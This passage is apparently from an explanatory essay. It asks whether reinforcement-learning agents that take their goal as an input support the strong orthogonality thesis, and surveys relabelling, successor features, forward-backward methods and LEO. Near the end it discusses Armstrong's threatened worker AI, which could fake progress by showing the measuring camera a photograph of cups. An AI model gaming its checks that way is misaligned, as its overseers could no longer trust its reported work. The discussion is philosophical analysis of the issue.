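# Do agents that can pursue many goals support the strong orthogonality thesis?

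## The strong orthogonality thesis and the argument from many goals

The orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent might pursue a noble, trivial or destructive end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, later split the thesis into a weak form, about which agents are possible, and a strong form, about whether such agents would have to be more complex or less efficient.

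Philosophers have argued about the thesis mostly through thought experiments, the best known of which imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Engineers have since built agents that take their goal as an input. One trained system can carry out thousands of different instructions in a simulated world without being changed between them. Such agents seem to support the thesis, because the same intelligence serves different goals. Whether they support the strong form depends on what that form claims and on what someone who rejects it would expect these agents to do.

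### Goals, policies and rewards

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. For example, a small household robot's final goal might be to deliver a cup. If the cup is behind the closed kitchen door, opening the door is an instrumental goal. The robot leaves the door shut when the cup is in the hall.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as π(a | h, g), the probability that the agent takes action a given its task g and its history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The reward is a number that measures progress on the task at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

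If the robot only ever fetches cups, its designers can leave the goal g out of its policy. The policy then contains rules like "from the hall, go to the kitchen", which send the robot to the wrong room when someone asks for a sock from the bedroom. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input alongside what the agent observes, so from the hall the robot goes to the kitchen for a cup and to the bedroom for a sock. It can use what it has learned about door handles and table legs on both errands. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives "universal policy" as another name for this kind of policy, and distinguishes learning many goals from learning many tasks, where the way the world works may also change. The many-goal case is cleaner for the orthogonality thesis because only the goal changes.

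The idea of one agent for many goals goes back to work by Kaelbling in 1993, according to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent example, a learner in the survival game Craftax that receives its goal as a line of text. It earns a reward of 1 when it achieves that goal and 0 at every other moment, even if it achieves a different goal. The learner uses the same parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for every goal.

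Zhu writes the training objective for an agent of this kind as an average:

maximise over π: E<sub>e,g</sub> [ expected sum over time of r<sub>g</sub>(s, a) ]

Here r<sub>g</sub>(s, a) is the reward under task g for taking action a in state s, and the outer average E runs over environments e and tasks g. The average weights each goal by how often it comes up. Suppose that in training a robot is told to fetch the cup 99 times in 100 and the sock once. If both tasks give the same reward, a robot that always fetches the cup, whatever the request, gets 99 per cent of the available reward. A goal that never comes up in training is not included in the average. An agent's goal distribution is the range of goals it meets in training, together with how often it meets each. Goal-conditioned generality is good performance by one goal-conditioned policy across many different goals.

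### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, though Bostrom qualifies the claim with "more or less" and "in principle". Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are artificial minds whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

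The thesis includes two hedges, "more or less" and "in principle." "More or less" allows for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated set of motives, and that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. For similar reasons, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that merely consulting them would cripple the agent. As for "in principle," Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

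Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and he would then be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The thin sense is also practical, because an experimenter can give an agent a goal and measure how well the agent achieves it, while no such test exists for wisdom about ends. This is why goal-conditioned agents are relevant to the thesis.

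### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms of the thesis appear in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The weak form is that for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated, inefficient or blind to facts about itself, and that it is as tractable as its goal.

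A goal is "tractable" if, roughly, a capable agent could work out how to achieve it. The article gives two goals that are not tractable. One is to make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, which nobody could work out how to do, whatever they were paid. The other is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is a contradiction. Making paperclips is tractable. If aliens offered someone a fortune for each paperclip, that person would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a great many. The strong form is the claim that however well someone could pursue a goal for pay, an agent with that goal as its final goal could do at least as well. For the paid person, making paperclips is an instrumental goal, so the strong form amounts to the claim that an agent gets no worse at pursuing an instrumental goal when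 it becomes a final one.

Yudkowsky specifies that the difficulty of a goal includes only the difficulty of finding actions in the world that bring it about. Suppose an agent with paperclips as its final goal had to use half its computing power to keep itself from drifting towards other goals, while a benevolent agent used none for this. Under Yudkowsky's condition, the extra computation would count against the strong thesis, because a defender could not treat staying loyal to paperclips as part of the goal's difficulty. Without the condition, a defender could attribute any handicap to the difficulty of the goal, which would make the strong thesis true by definition.

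Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, offers a more exact reading in *the obliqueness thesis*. Measure complexity by the length of the computer code needed to specify a thing. The strong form then implies, approximately:

complexity of agent = complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal + a constant

Importantly, no term in the sum depends on how well the intelligence suits the goal. But Yudkowsky's wording covers efficiency as well as code length, and it is less clear how much inefficiency would refute the thesis. In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposes that a paperclip maximiser with 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent, given equal resources, would be good enough for the thesis to hold. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which efficiency must approach 100 per cent as agents become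 more sophisticated.

Both forms of the thesis require the space of possible designs to contain at least one suitable agent for each goal, but they do not require every design to suit every goal. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose formulation lets it care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Reworking it to care about, say, creating diamonds in the outside world would not be easy, but this limitation of one design does not contradict the thesis.

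Other authors use "strong" for different claims. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) define strong orthogonality as the claim that more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any given environment. Their weak version says that each such pair is compatible in some environment. In their counterexamples, an agent surrounded by powerful rivals rewrites its own goals because the rivals would not otherwise believe its promises. An agent without such rivals would not have this reason, so the examples count only against the strong version. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) disputes the expectation that a self-improving intelligence will stay bound to whatever simple goal emerged in its training. An agent could fit Yudkowsky's strong form and still be unlikely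 to survive competition. From here on, "strong" has Yudkowsky's sense, that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

### Building for any goal and switching between goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes design-time orthogonality, where someone could build an agent for any goal, from run-time orthogonality, where one finished agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. This distinction is important for goal-conditioned agents.

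Millidge's model of run-time orthogonality is a planner with three separable parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each action, a reward function ranks the predicted outcomes, and a planning procedure searches for the action with the highest-ranked outcome. If the reward function is replaced, the other two parts work as before. Many trained agents instead map observations directly to actions, without separable parts, and a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

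As a commenter on Millidge's essay objected, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's theses are about which goals an agent can be given at design time, whereas switching goals happens at run time. Still, run-time flexibility over a set of goals implies design-time possibility over the same set, at least if an agent with a fixed goal input counts as having that goal. If a finished agent can switch among a thousand goals, permanently fixing its input at one of them produces an agent for that goal. The reverse does not follow. Engineers might be able to build an excellent separate agent for every goal, even if none of those agents could pursue any other goal. That would fully satisfy the strong thesis without a single goal-conditioned agent. An agent's success at switching goals can therefore support the thesis more than a failure can undermine it, because a failure may show only that its designers chose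 the wrong architecture.

### The inference from many goals

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from goal-conditioned agents to the strong thesis runs as follows.

1. A single trained agent takes its goal as an input and performs well at many different goals.
2. When the goal changes, the agent's skill stays: the same parameters, and the same knowledge of the world, serve the new goal.
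3. So the agent's skill is separable from the ends it serves.
4. So an agent with any tractable final goal could be just as capable, at no cost beyond the difficulty of the goal.

It is easier to measure whether an agent performs well at many goals than to establish whether it keeps its skill when the goal changes, because an agent can score well on a thousand goals without any shared skill. *Autotelic Agents* points out that a collection of separate policies, with a selector that looks up the right one for each goal, also fits the formal definition of a goal-conditioned policy. A collection of a thousand policies, each trained on a single goal, would be of some interest for the design-time claim, since it would contain a capable agent for each of those goals. But it would give little reason to expect a capable agent for a goal that none of the policies was trained on. That inference requires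 an agent that carries something over from one goal to another.

The step from separable skill to the strong orthogonality thesis is by far the largest in the argument. It requires generalizing from the goals that were tested to all tractable goals, and from agents that can handle a game or a simulated room to highly intelligent agents. It also requires counting a goal given as an input as a final goal. Good performance alone cannot establish the further claim that there is no extra difficulty, because an agent may do well at a goal but still do worse than it would have if it did not have to pursue all the others too.

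This makes the argument inductive, so the strong thesis could be false even if all the observations are correct. It can still be a good argument, and the useful question is how much the observations should change an undecided reader's confidence in the thesis.

### What would count as evidence

A standard answer comes from the law of likelihood, a principle in the philosophy of statistics. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* states the law as follows: an observation E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if E is more probable supposing H₁ than supposing H₂ (P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂)). The philosopher Elliott Sober counts Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations as an application of the law, since the bending of starlight near the sun favoured Einstein's theory of relativity.

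The robot in the flat was trained on cups and socks, and now somebody asks it for a spoon. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is 90 per cent likely if the strong thesis is true and 30 per cent likely if a certain rival is true. Success then favours the thesis by three to one, and a person who started at even odds between the two should end at 75 per cent for the thesis. If the rival also makes success 90 per cent likely, the odds do not change. Evidence in this sense always supports one hypothesis against another, so how much the robot's success supports the strong thesis depends on the rival.

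Armstrong defines two claims against the orthogonality thesis, both about superintelligent agents that humans might design. Convergence is the claim that all such agents would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of motives among living humans. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no such agent could have. Convergence implies incompleteness, but incompleteness alone is enough to contradict the thesis.

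Taylor calls an extreme version of convergence "diagonality", in which final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both this and the strong thesis, arguing that agents do not divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes the pursuit of greater intelligence itself as a candidate for that single point. Convergence of this kind is easy to confuse with a claim about means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for a wide range of final goals. This idea is compatible with orthogonality, because agents with different final goals could all seek power as a means.

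One argument for incompleteness is that powerful agents may be able to stably hold only goals about their own sense data, because those are the only goals that an agent's internal training can adequately supervise. Such agents could not stably hold goals about the outside world, including human welfare. Arbital reports that Christiano takes this possibility seriously, though he doesn't think it is the most likely one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that intelligence and values are separate. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently laden with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same holds for artificial agents, some combinations of skill and goal may never arise.

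The mildest rival view is efficiency loss, which holds that an agent can have any tractable goal, but that some goals make it less capable by requiring extra computation or memory, or by slowing its learning. This view is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one, so an argument for the strong thesis in particular has to rule it out.

Armstrong framed convergence and incompleteness as claims about superintelligence, so applying them to present agents takes some interpretation. For example, someone who believes in convergence need not expect signs of it in an agent that plays a survival game. The table gives the most natural reading of each hypothesis. Following Yudkowsky's condition, "equal difficulty" in the table refers to the outward search for actions.

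| Hypothesis | Which goals a goal-conditioned agent can serve | How skill holds up when the goal changes | What happens as agents become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | Any tractable goal, given a suitable design | Equally well for goals of equal difficulty, given a suitable design | The range of goals stays as wide |
| Convergence | Possibly very many, at low capability | Possibly well, at low capability | The range narrows until agents pursue one of a few goals, whatever the input |
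| Incompleteness | Many, with large classes missing under every design | Well inside the reachable classes, badly outside them | The missing classes stay missing |
| Efficiency loss | Possibly any tractable goal | Worse for some goals than for others of equal difficulty, under every design | The shortfall persists |

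## How one agent is trained to pursue many goals

An agent transfers skill from one goal to another only if some part of it does the same useful work for both. Which part does so depends on where the goal enters the agent. Engineers have several designs for this, most dating from 2015 to 2021. Recent systems mainly combine these designs or run them at a larger scale.

### The goal as an input

The household robot's state s describes which room it is in, which doors are open and what it is holding at one moment. The goal g is given as extra numbers alongside those for the state. These numbers can represent "cup", the coordinates of a spot on the floor or, as in instruction-following language models, a piece of text. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), with the state replacing the full history.

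*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, treats the goal as part of an enlarged state (s, g). Each action changes s in the usual way and leaves g alone until the end of the episode, which is a single attempt at the task. On this view a many-goal agent is an ordinary agent with a note in its pocket that stays the same for the whole errand. Training maximises

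J(π) = E<sub>g∼p(g)</sub> [ expected sum over t of γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, g) ]

This is Zhu's average over tasks for a single environment, with the goal distribution p(g) and the discount factor γ written out. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if the next move earns it, as 0.9 if it comes one move later, and as 0.81 if it comes two moves later.

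The agent also needs to estimate how well it is doing before any reward arrives. The value function V(s, g) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it pursues goal g. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the requested object, and the errand then ends. If the hall is three moves from the cup and one from the sock, V(hall, cup) is 0.81 and V(hall, sock) is 1.

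A related function, Q(s, a, g), gives the value of taking action a first and pursuing g from then on, so the agent can simply pick the action with the highest Q. After each move from s to s′, training nudges Q(s, a, g) towards

r(s′, g) + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′, g)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Success therefore spreads backwards. The estimate for the kitchen doorway rises once the robot has reached a cup from there, and the estimate for the hall rises next, because a move from the hall leads to the doorway.

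Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) introduced the single network for V(s, g) in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. Earlier networks estimated value from the state alone and needed retraining for each new goal. Schaul and colleagues represented the state and the goal as separate lists of numbers and trained the network to predict value from both. It gave useful estimates even for goals that were not used in training. According to Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, this kind of generalisation relies on interpolation. For example, a robot that has practised reaching for cups at the left and right ends of a shelf will probably be able to reach one in the middle.

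### Turning failures into successes

An agent rewarded only for success has almost nothing to learn from at first, because it almost never succeeds. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard remedy in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They illustrate it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

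The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a game with a row of zeros and ones. Each action flips one digit, and the learner has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It loses a point on every move until the row matches the target. With 40 digits there are more than a trillion possible rows, so a learner that starts by flipping digits at random will in practice never reach the target.

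Here is what an episode might look like with four digits. The learner starts at 0000, and its goal is 1101.

| Move | Digit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1101 | Reward if the goal is 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Second | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Third | 1110 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Second | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

The episode failed to reach 1101, and because every move received the same penalty, the learner can't tell which moves were good. The training program now stores a second copy of the episode in which the goal is 1010, the row where the learner ended up, and recalculates the rewards. In this copy, the fourth move reaches the goal. Training on it raises the value of flipping the second digit when the row is 1110 and the goal is 1010, which in turn raises the value of the earlier moves. The route unnecessarily flipped the second digit twice,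 but the learner estimates the value of each move separately, so it can later combine moves into a shorter route.

Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. Flipping the second digit of 1110 gives 1010 whatever the learner was trying to achieve. The record of moves therefore stays accurate for every goal, and only the rewards need to change. The program must be able to calculate the reward for a substitute goal, and the learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

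An ordinary learner solved the game with up to 13 digits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. The best version relabelled each move with four or eight situations from later in the same episode. This shifts practice towards goals that the agent already tends to reach, so the goals in training no longer quite follow the distribution that the designers chose.

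The robotic arm learned faster when the target position varied between episodes than when it stayed fixed, and Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. So practice at one goal improved performance at others, which would not happen if the agent were a collection of unrelated policies. The goals were similar, though, and within each task differed only in where one object should end up.

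### Successor features

A network with a goal input mixes two kinds of knowledge: where actions lead, and how good it is to end up there. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated them, building on an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as which room the robot enters, and write the reward as a weighted sum of those features:

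r = φ · w

The weights w express the goal. Because they stay the same throughout an episode, they factor out of the sum of future rewards:

Q(s, a) = E[φ<sub>1</sub> · w + γ φ<sub>2</sub> · w + γ² φ<sub>3</sub> · w + …] = ψ(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action a and then follows a particular policy. The agent learns ψ once for that policy. When the goal changes, it multiplies the same ψ by new weights.

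Imagine a flat with three rooms in a line: hall, kitchen, bedroom. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room, and the features record which room it is in after the step. Let γ be 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. The robot has already learned a kitchen policy, which takes it to the kitchen and keeps it there, and a bedroom policy, which does the same for the bedroom.

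If the robot follows the kitchen policy from the hall, it is in the kitchen after every step, so its kitchen total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it follows the bedroom policy, it passes through the kitchen once and is in the bedroom from then on, so its kitchen total is 1 and its bedroom total is 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. The table also includes options where the robot first waits in the hall for one step.

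| From the hall | Hall total | Kitchen total | Bedroom total | Score for w = (0, 1, 3) | Score for w = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move, then kitchen policy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Move, then bedroom policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Wait, then kitchen policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then bedroom policy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Now the owner wants the robot near a sleeping child, and values a step in the hall at 0, in the kitchen at 1 and in the bedroom at 3. These weights, (0, 1, 3), are the only new thing the robot has learned. Moving and then following the bedroom policy scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4, the highest of the four options, so the robot sets off for the bedroom.

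Next the owner wants the robot to wait in the hall for a parcel, so the weights are (1, 0, 0). Both stored policies leave the hall. But waiting scores 1 and moving scores 0, so the robot waits, and at the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again. It earns 2, which neither stored policy would have earned. In each state, the robot takes the action with the best score under any stored policy. Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement, and they proved that, if the forecasts are exact, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy.

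The robot fails at the same goal if it starts in the bedroom. The kitchen policy would take it to the kitchen and no farther, and the bedroom policy would keep it where it is, so every forecast has a zero in the hall column. All its options tie at 0, although walking to the hall would earn 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. The weights are right, and the robot has already been through every door it needs while heading to the kitchen. But it lacks a forecast for a policy that goes on to the hall, because no earlier goal required one. A planner with a map of the three rooms would find the route immediately.

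Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly such an agent can do. With exact forecasts, its shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest feature size) × (distance from w to the nearest weights already learned)

For the parcel goal this comes to about 5.7, but the most the robot could earn is 2. The guarantee is useful only for goals close to those the agent has already learned.

In one experiment, an agent with successor features had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in a four-room world, while the value of each type of object changed 250 times. It earned more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused old policies without successor features, which in turn earned about twice as much as one that had to relearn. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching 4 of 12 targets and improved at the other 8 as well. However, the designers had given the arm a feature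 for its distance to each of the 12 targets, which prepared it for the 8 new goals.

### Rewards supplied after training

Forward-backward methods let someone specify the reward after training, without hand-made features. Touati and Ollivier introduced them in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). The agent explores without any reward and learns two functions. The forward function F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go from s after action a if it follows policy z, where z is a list of numbers that picks out one policy from a continuous family. The backward function B(s′, a′) summarises how the agent can get to s′ and take action a′ there. Training adjusts both functions until F · B matches how often, with discounting, policy z leads from taking a in s to taking a′ in s′. Given a reward r, the agent averages r × B over its recorded experience to get z, then takes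 the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. It can pursue rewards that a goal-reaching agent cannot express, such as going to the nearer of two targets or reaching one while avoiding forbidden places. In the flat, z for the parcel goal would select a policy that walks from the bedroom to the hall.

Touati and Ollivier prove that if training is perfect, the resulting policy is optimal for every possible reward in that environment. This supports run-time orthogonality, since one finished agent could serve any reward within its world. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exact functions F and B need at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A robot that moves continuously would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the agent's estimates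 are arbitrarily far off. Ollivier (2025) explains in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that a code of finite length has to lump some rewards together, so the agent follows the same policy for all of them. In one maze, an agent with a 25-number code often stopped right next to its goal.

Training is another obstacle. Zheng and colleagues found that the standard procedure failed to converge to an exact solution even in a world with three states. Their simpler version learns forecasts only for the behaviour in the recorded data, and scored 24 per cent higher on average across ten test domains. Despite these problems, recent work described in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) has scaled the approach up to control humanoid robots.

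### Learning about every goal at once

Relabelling usually teaches an agent about one or a few extra goals from each episode. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that teaches it about all of them. Similarly, someone who walks to the supermarket may pass the dentist and the turning for the gym, and could remember both for later. In 1993, Kaelbling proposed updating on every goal, but relabelling every move for each goal takes far too much computation with a modern network and hundreds of goals.

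Their method, LEO, removes the goal from the input. The network receives only the state and produces a table of Q-values with a row for each goal and a column for each action. The loss, which training minimises, is the usual one with every goal side by side:

L = (**R**(s′) + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> **Q**(s′, a′) − **Q**(s, a))²

The bold letters stand for lists with one entry per goal, and the maximum selects the best next action separately for each entry. A single pass through the network therefore updates the estimates for all goals. To act, the agent uses only the row for the goal it is given. With 512 goals, LEO was 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabelling every move 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO.

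The drawback is that the network has to produce estimates for 512 goals when the agent needs only one. Matthews and colleagues therefore added a conventional network, which takes the goal as an input, and trained both on the same experience. They call the pair Dual LEO. In one version, the agent scores each action by adding 0.3 times LEO's estimate to 0.7 times the conventional network's. In the other, a conventional policy chooses the actions, and training pushes it towards the action with the highest LEO estimate.

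Matthews and colleagues tested these agents in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode and shows the agent only part of it. The full game had 512 goals and a simplified one had 136. The goals ranged from standing next to a cow to crafting a diamond pickaxe. In the simplified game, a conventional agent that learned only about its current goal did well, and Dual LEO was only marginally better. In the full game, the conventional agents did poorly, LEO did clearly better, and Dual LEO did better still. The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to reach points in a maze by dividing the floor into a grid of goals. LEO beat the alternatives in a small maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one.

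An agent's attempts at some goals can help it learn others, as happened with collecting coal. A conventional network on its own never learned to collect coal. Within Dual LEO, the LEO network learned from coal the agent had picked up while pursuing other goals, and became able to collect it some of the time when asked. Dual LEO's conventional network learned from those successes and went on to collect coal far more reliably than LEO did.

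The first version of Dual LEO succeeded at a much narrower range of goals than the number 512 suggests, however. Matthews and colleagues report that after a billion steps it collected one piece of wood every time, made a stone pickaxe 87 per cent of the time and collected two pieces of coal 23 per cent of the time. On more than half of the goals, its success rate rounds to zero. Many of the goals are also near-duplicates. For example, having a tree on the left, on the right, above and below count as four goals. The failures are weak evidence against the strong thesis, because most of them concern long or dangerous quests that would be difficult for any agent.

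### What stays the same when the goal changes

How much of the agent serves every goal differs from design to design. The last row of the table is Millidge's planner.

| Design | Same for every goal | Different for each goal | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a goal input | All parameters | The goal input | A description in the same format, close enough to the training goals for interpolation |
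| Successor features | The features, and the forecasts for each stored policy | The weights w | New weights, and a stored policy that leads somewhere useful |
| Forward-backward | The functions F and B | The code z, and the policy it selects | A reward that the code can represent |
| LEO | The network up to its final layer | The row of outputs, with its own parameters | A new row and more training |
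| Planner with a world model | The world model and the search procedure | The reward function | A new reward function |

Shared parameters are easy to verify but are poor evidence of shared knowledge. A network with a goal input uses all its parameters for every goal, but its design does not separate what it knows about doors from what it does about cups. The evidence that it is more than a collection of separate policies comes from training. The robot arm learned faster with varied targets, and Dual LEO learned about coal while pursuing other goals.

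Successor features separate knowledge from goals explicitly, but less completely than the formula suggests. The weights that represent the goal can change freely, but the forecasts describe where particular policies lead, and the agent learned those policies for particular goals. This is why the robot in the bedroom could not find the hall. Forward-backward methods reduce this dependence by covering a whole family of policies, within the limits of their encoding.

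A world model has no such dependence built into it. Its prediction that a door will open if the robot pushes it doesn't refer to cups or socks. An agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions, and searches well enough, has the separable skill the argument requires, at least where its predictions are accurate. Most agents with a goal input weren't designed with a world model, though training may have produced something equivalent inside the network.

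## From goals taken on request to goals of the agent's own

A robot that uses one map of the flat to find both cups and socks still fetches them only when somebody asks. The strong thesis is about final goals, so the argument from many goals needs a step from goals an agent takes on request to goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Armstrong both defend such a step, and they start from the example of people who work for pay or under threat.

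### The aliens' offer

On Arbital, Yudkowsky also uses the aliens who pay for paperclips, discussed earlier in explaining what makes a goal tractable, to argue for the strong thesis. Anyone who accepts their offer has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that would produce many. These are ordinary questions of fact, though they may be large practical ones about steel and factories. The workers would also grow food and eat it, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved.

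The payment gives people a reason to ask these questions, but it doesn't help them find the answers. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions unpaid, and Yudkowsky concludes that it could pursue paperclips at least as well as the paid people do. The argument draws on David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and what ought to be. Predicting how many paperclips a plan will yield takes only statements about what is, so an agent with strange values can still predict well.

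Yudkowsky also describes how the conclusion could be false. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot also limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for the aliens' money would not need the blind spot, so it could plan better. The thought experiment makes it plausible that an agent could manage the task of making paperclips. Whether an agent could care about that task for its own sake without a handicap is a separate question.

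Another objection is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always gather them better than one that needs them to make paperclips. In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Yudkowsky answers by tracing the paperclip maker's subgoals. To make paperclips, the agent has to control matter, so it explores, and to explore it builds space probes. Twenty levels down, it is laying rails for a cart of titanium. At each level it must avoid undermining the goals above, but so must an agent that wants resources for their own sake. Most of the agent's thinking is about tasks like building probes and laying rails, and little of it would change if the final goal were different.

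Yudkowsky allows that some goals might take more computation to check. An agent that wanted people to flourish might use 5 per cent more computation to make sure, for example, that none of its own calculations was sentient. It would still be competent and would accept the extra computation, which is within the margin Yudkowsky allows for the thesis. Christiano doubts that the lower levels can be so independent of the top-level goal. If an agent devotes a billionth of its storage to its goal, the goal can inform decisions only down to a certain level of detail. An agent with a more complicated goal may then need to do at least slightly more work.

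### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong first observes that people's instrumental goals seem to vary far more than their final goals. People walk dogs, solve equations and put sharks into tanks, often for the same few underlying reasons. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost any task and attend to its smallest details. The gun doesn't change their intelligence or ability. If designers could turn every such instrumental goal into some AI's final goal, the range of possible final goals would be very wide.

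Armstrong combines the threatened person and the gun wielder in one program. One part, the worker, is a human-level AI that values its own survival, or something else that the second part controls, above everything else. The second part makes the threats and can be simple. It measures progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the worker if progress is poor. A gentler version is modelled on a corporation, with an internal reward in place of wages. In both versions the whole program pursues G, although the worker cares only about survival or reward.

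A threatened worker can also avoid the threat without doing its task. If the measuring part counts cups with a camera, the worker might show the camera a photograph of cups. A more capable worker is better at both fetching cups and faking them, so the measuring part has to keep improving, which adds difficulty beyond that of fetching cups. Armstrong suggests that a worker resembling a human would soon adopt G as its own goal, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, and designers could then remove the threat. But the argument depends on this change from an instrumental to a final goal, and Armstrong's case for it rests on a fact about human psychology.

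Armstrong gives an argument that doesn't involve a threat. It uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, including questions about what would happen after a given decision. Designers attach the oracle to a human-level agent whose goal is G. The agent asks what each of its options would lead to and chooses the one that is best for G, so together they act as a superintelligent agent with goal G. Someone who denies that such an agent is possible has to either deny that anyone could build the oracle or explain why its predictions would fail when the questions served G.

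But the agent can only ask about options it thinks of. A plan with 20 moves and four choices at each move has more than a trillion versions, too many to ask about one by one. The agent would do better to ask, "Which plan leads to the most cups?" To answer, the oracle has to search for a plan that achieves a given goal, as a goal-conditioned agent does.

Another of Armstrong's constructions is even closer to present agents. A benevolent superintelligence might pursue almost any goal G for one day if somebody promised it something good enough afterwards. Its designers could switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy the next morning. To deny that this could produce an agent for G, one must believe that an algorithm can take certain actions if it will stay on afterwards, but that no algorithm can take the same actions if it will not. Armstrong concedes that whether such tricks work depends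 on how the AI is set up. He also says that the arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it.

### Fixing the goal input

A goal-conditioned policy seems to do what Armstrong's worker does, without the gun. Engineers can take a trained policy π(a | s, g), choose one goal g\*, and fix the input permanently:

π\*(a | s) = π(a | s, g\*)

If g\* is "cup", the new robot does in every state what the old one did when somebody asked for a cup. It fetches cups exactly as well as before, but it no longer takes requests.

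The construction also suits Taylor's reading of the strong thesis, which measures complexity by length of code. To specify the fixed robot, a programmer needs the code for the policy, a description of the goal and a short instruction that joins them:

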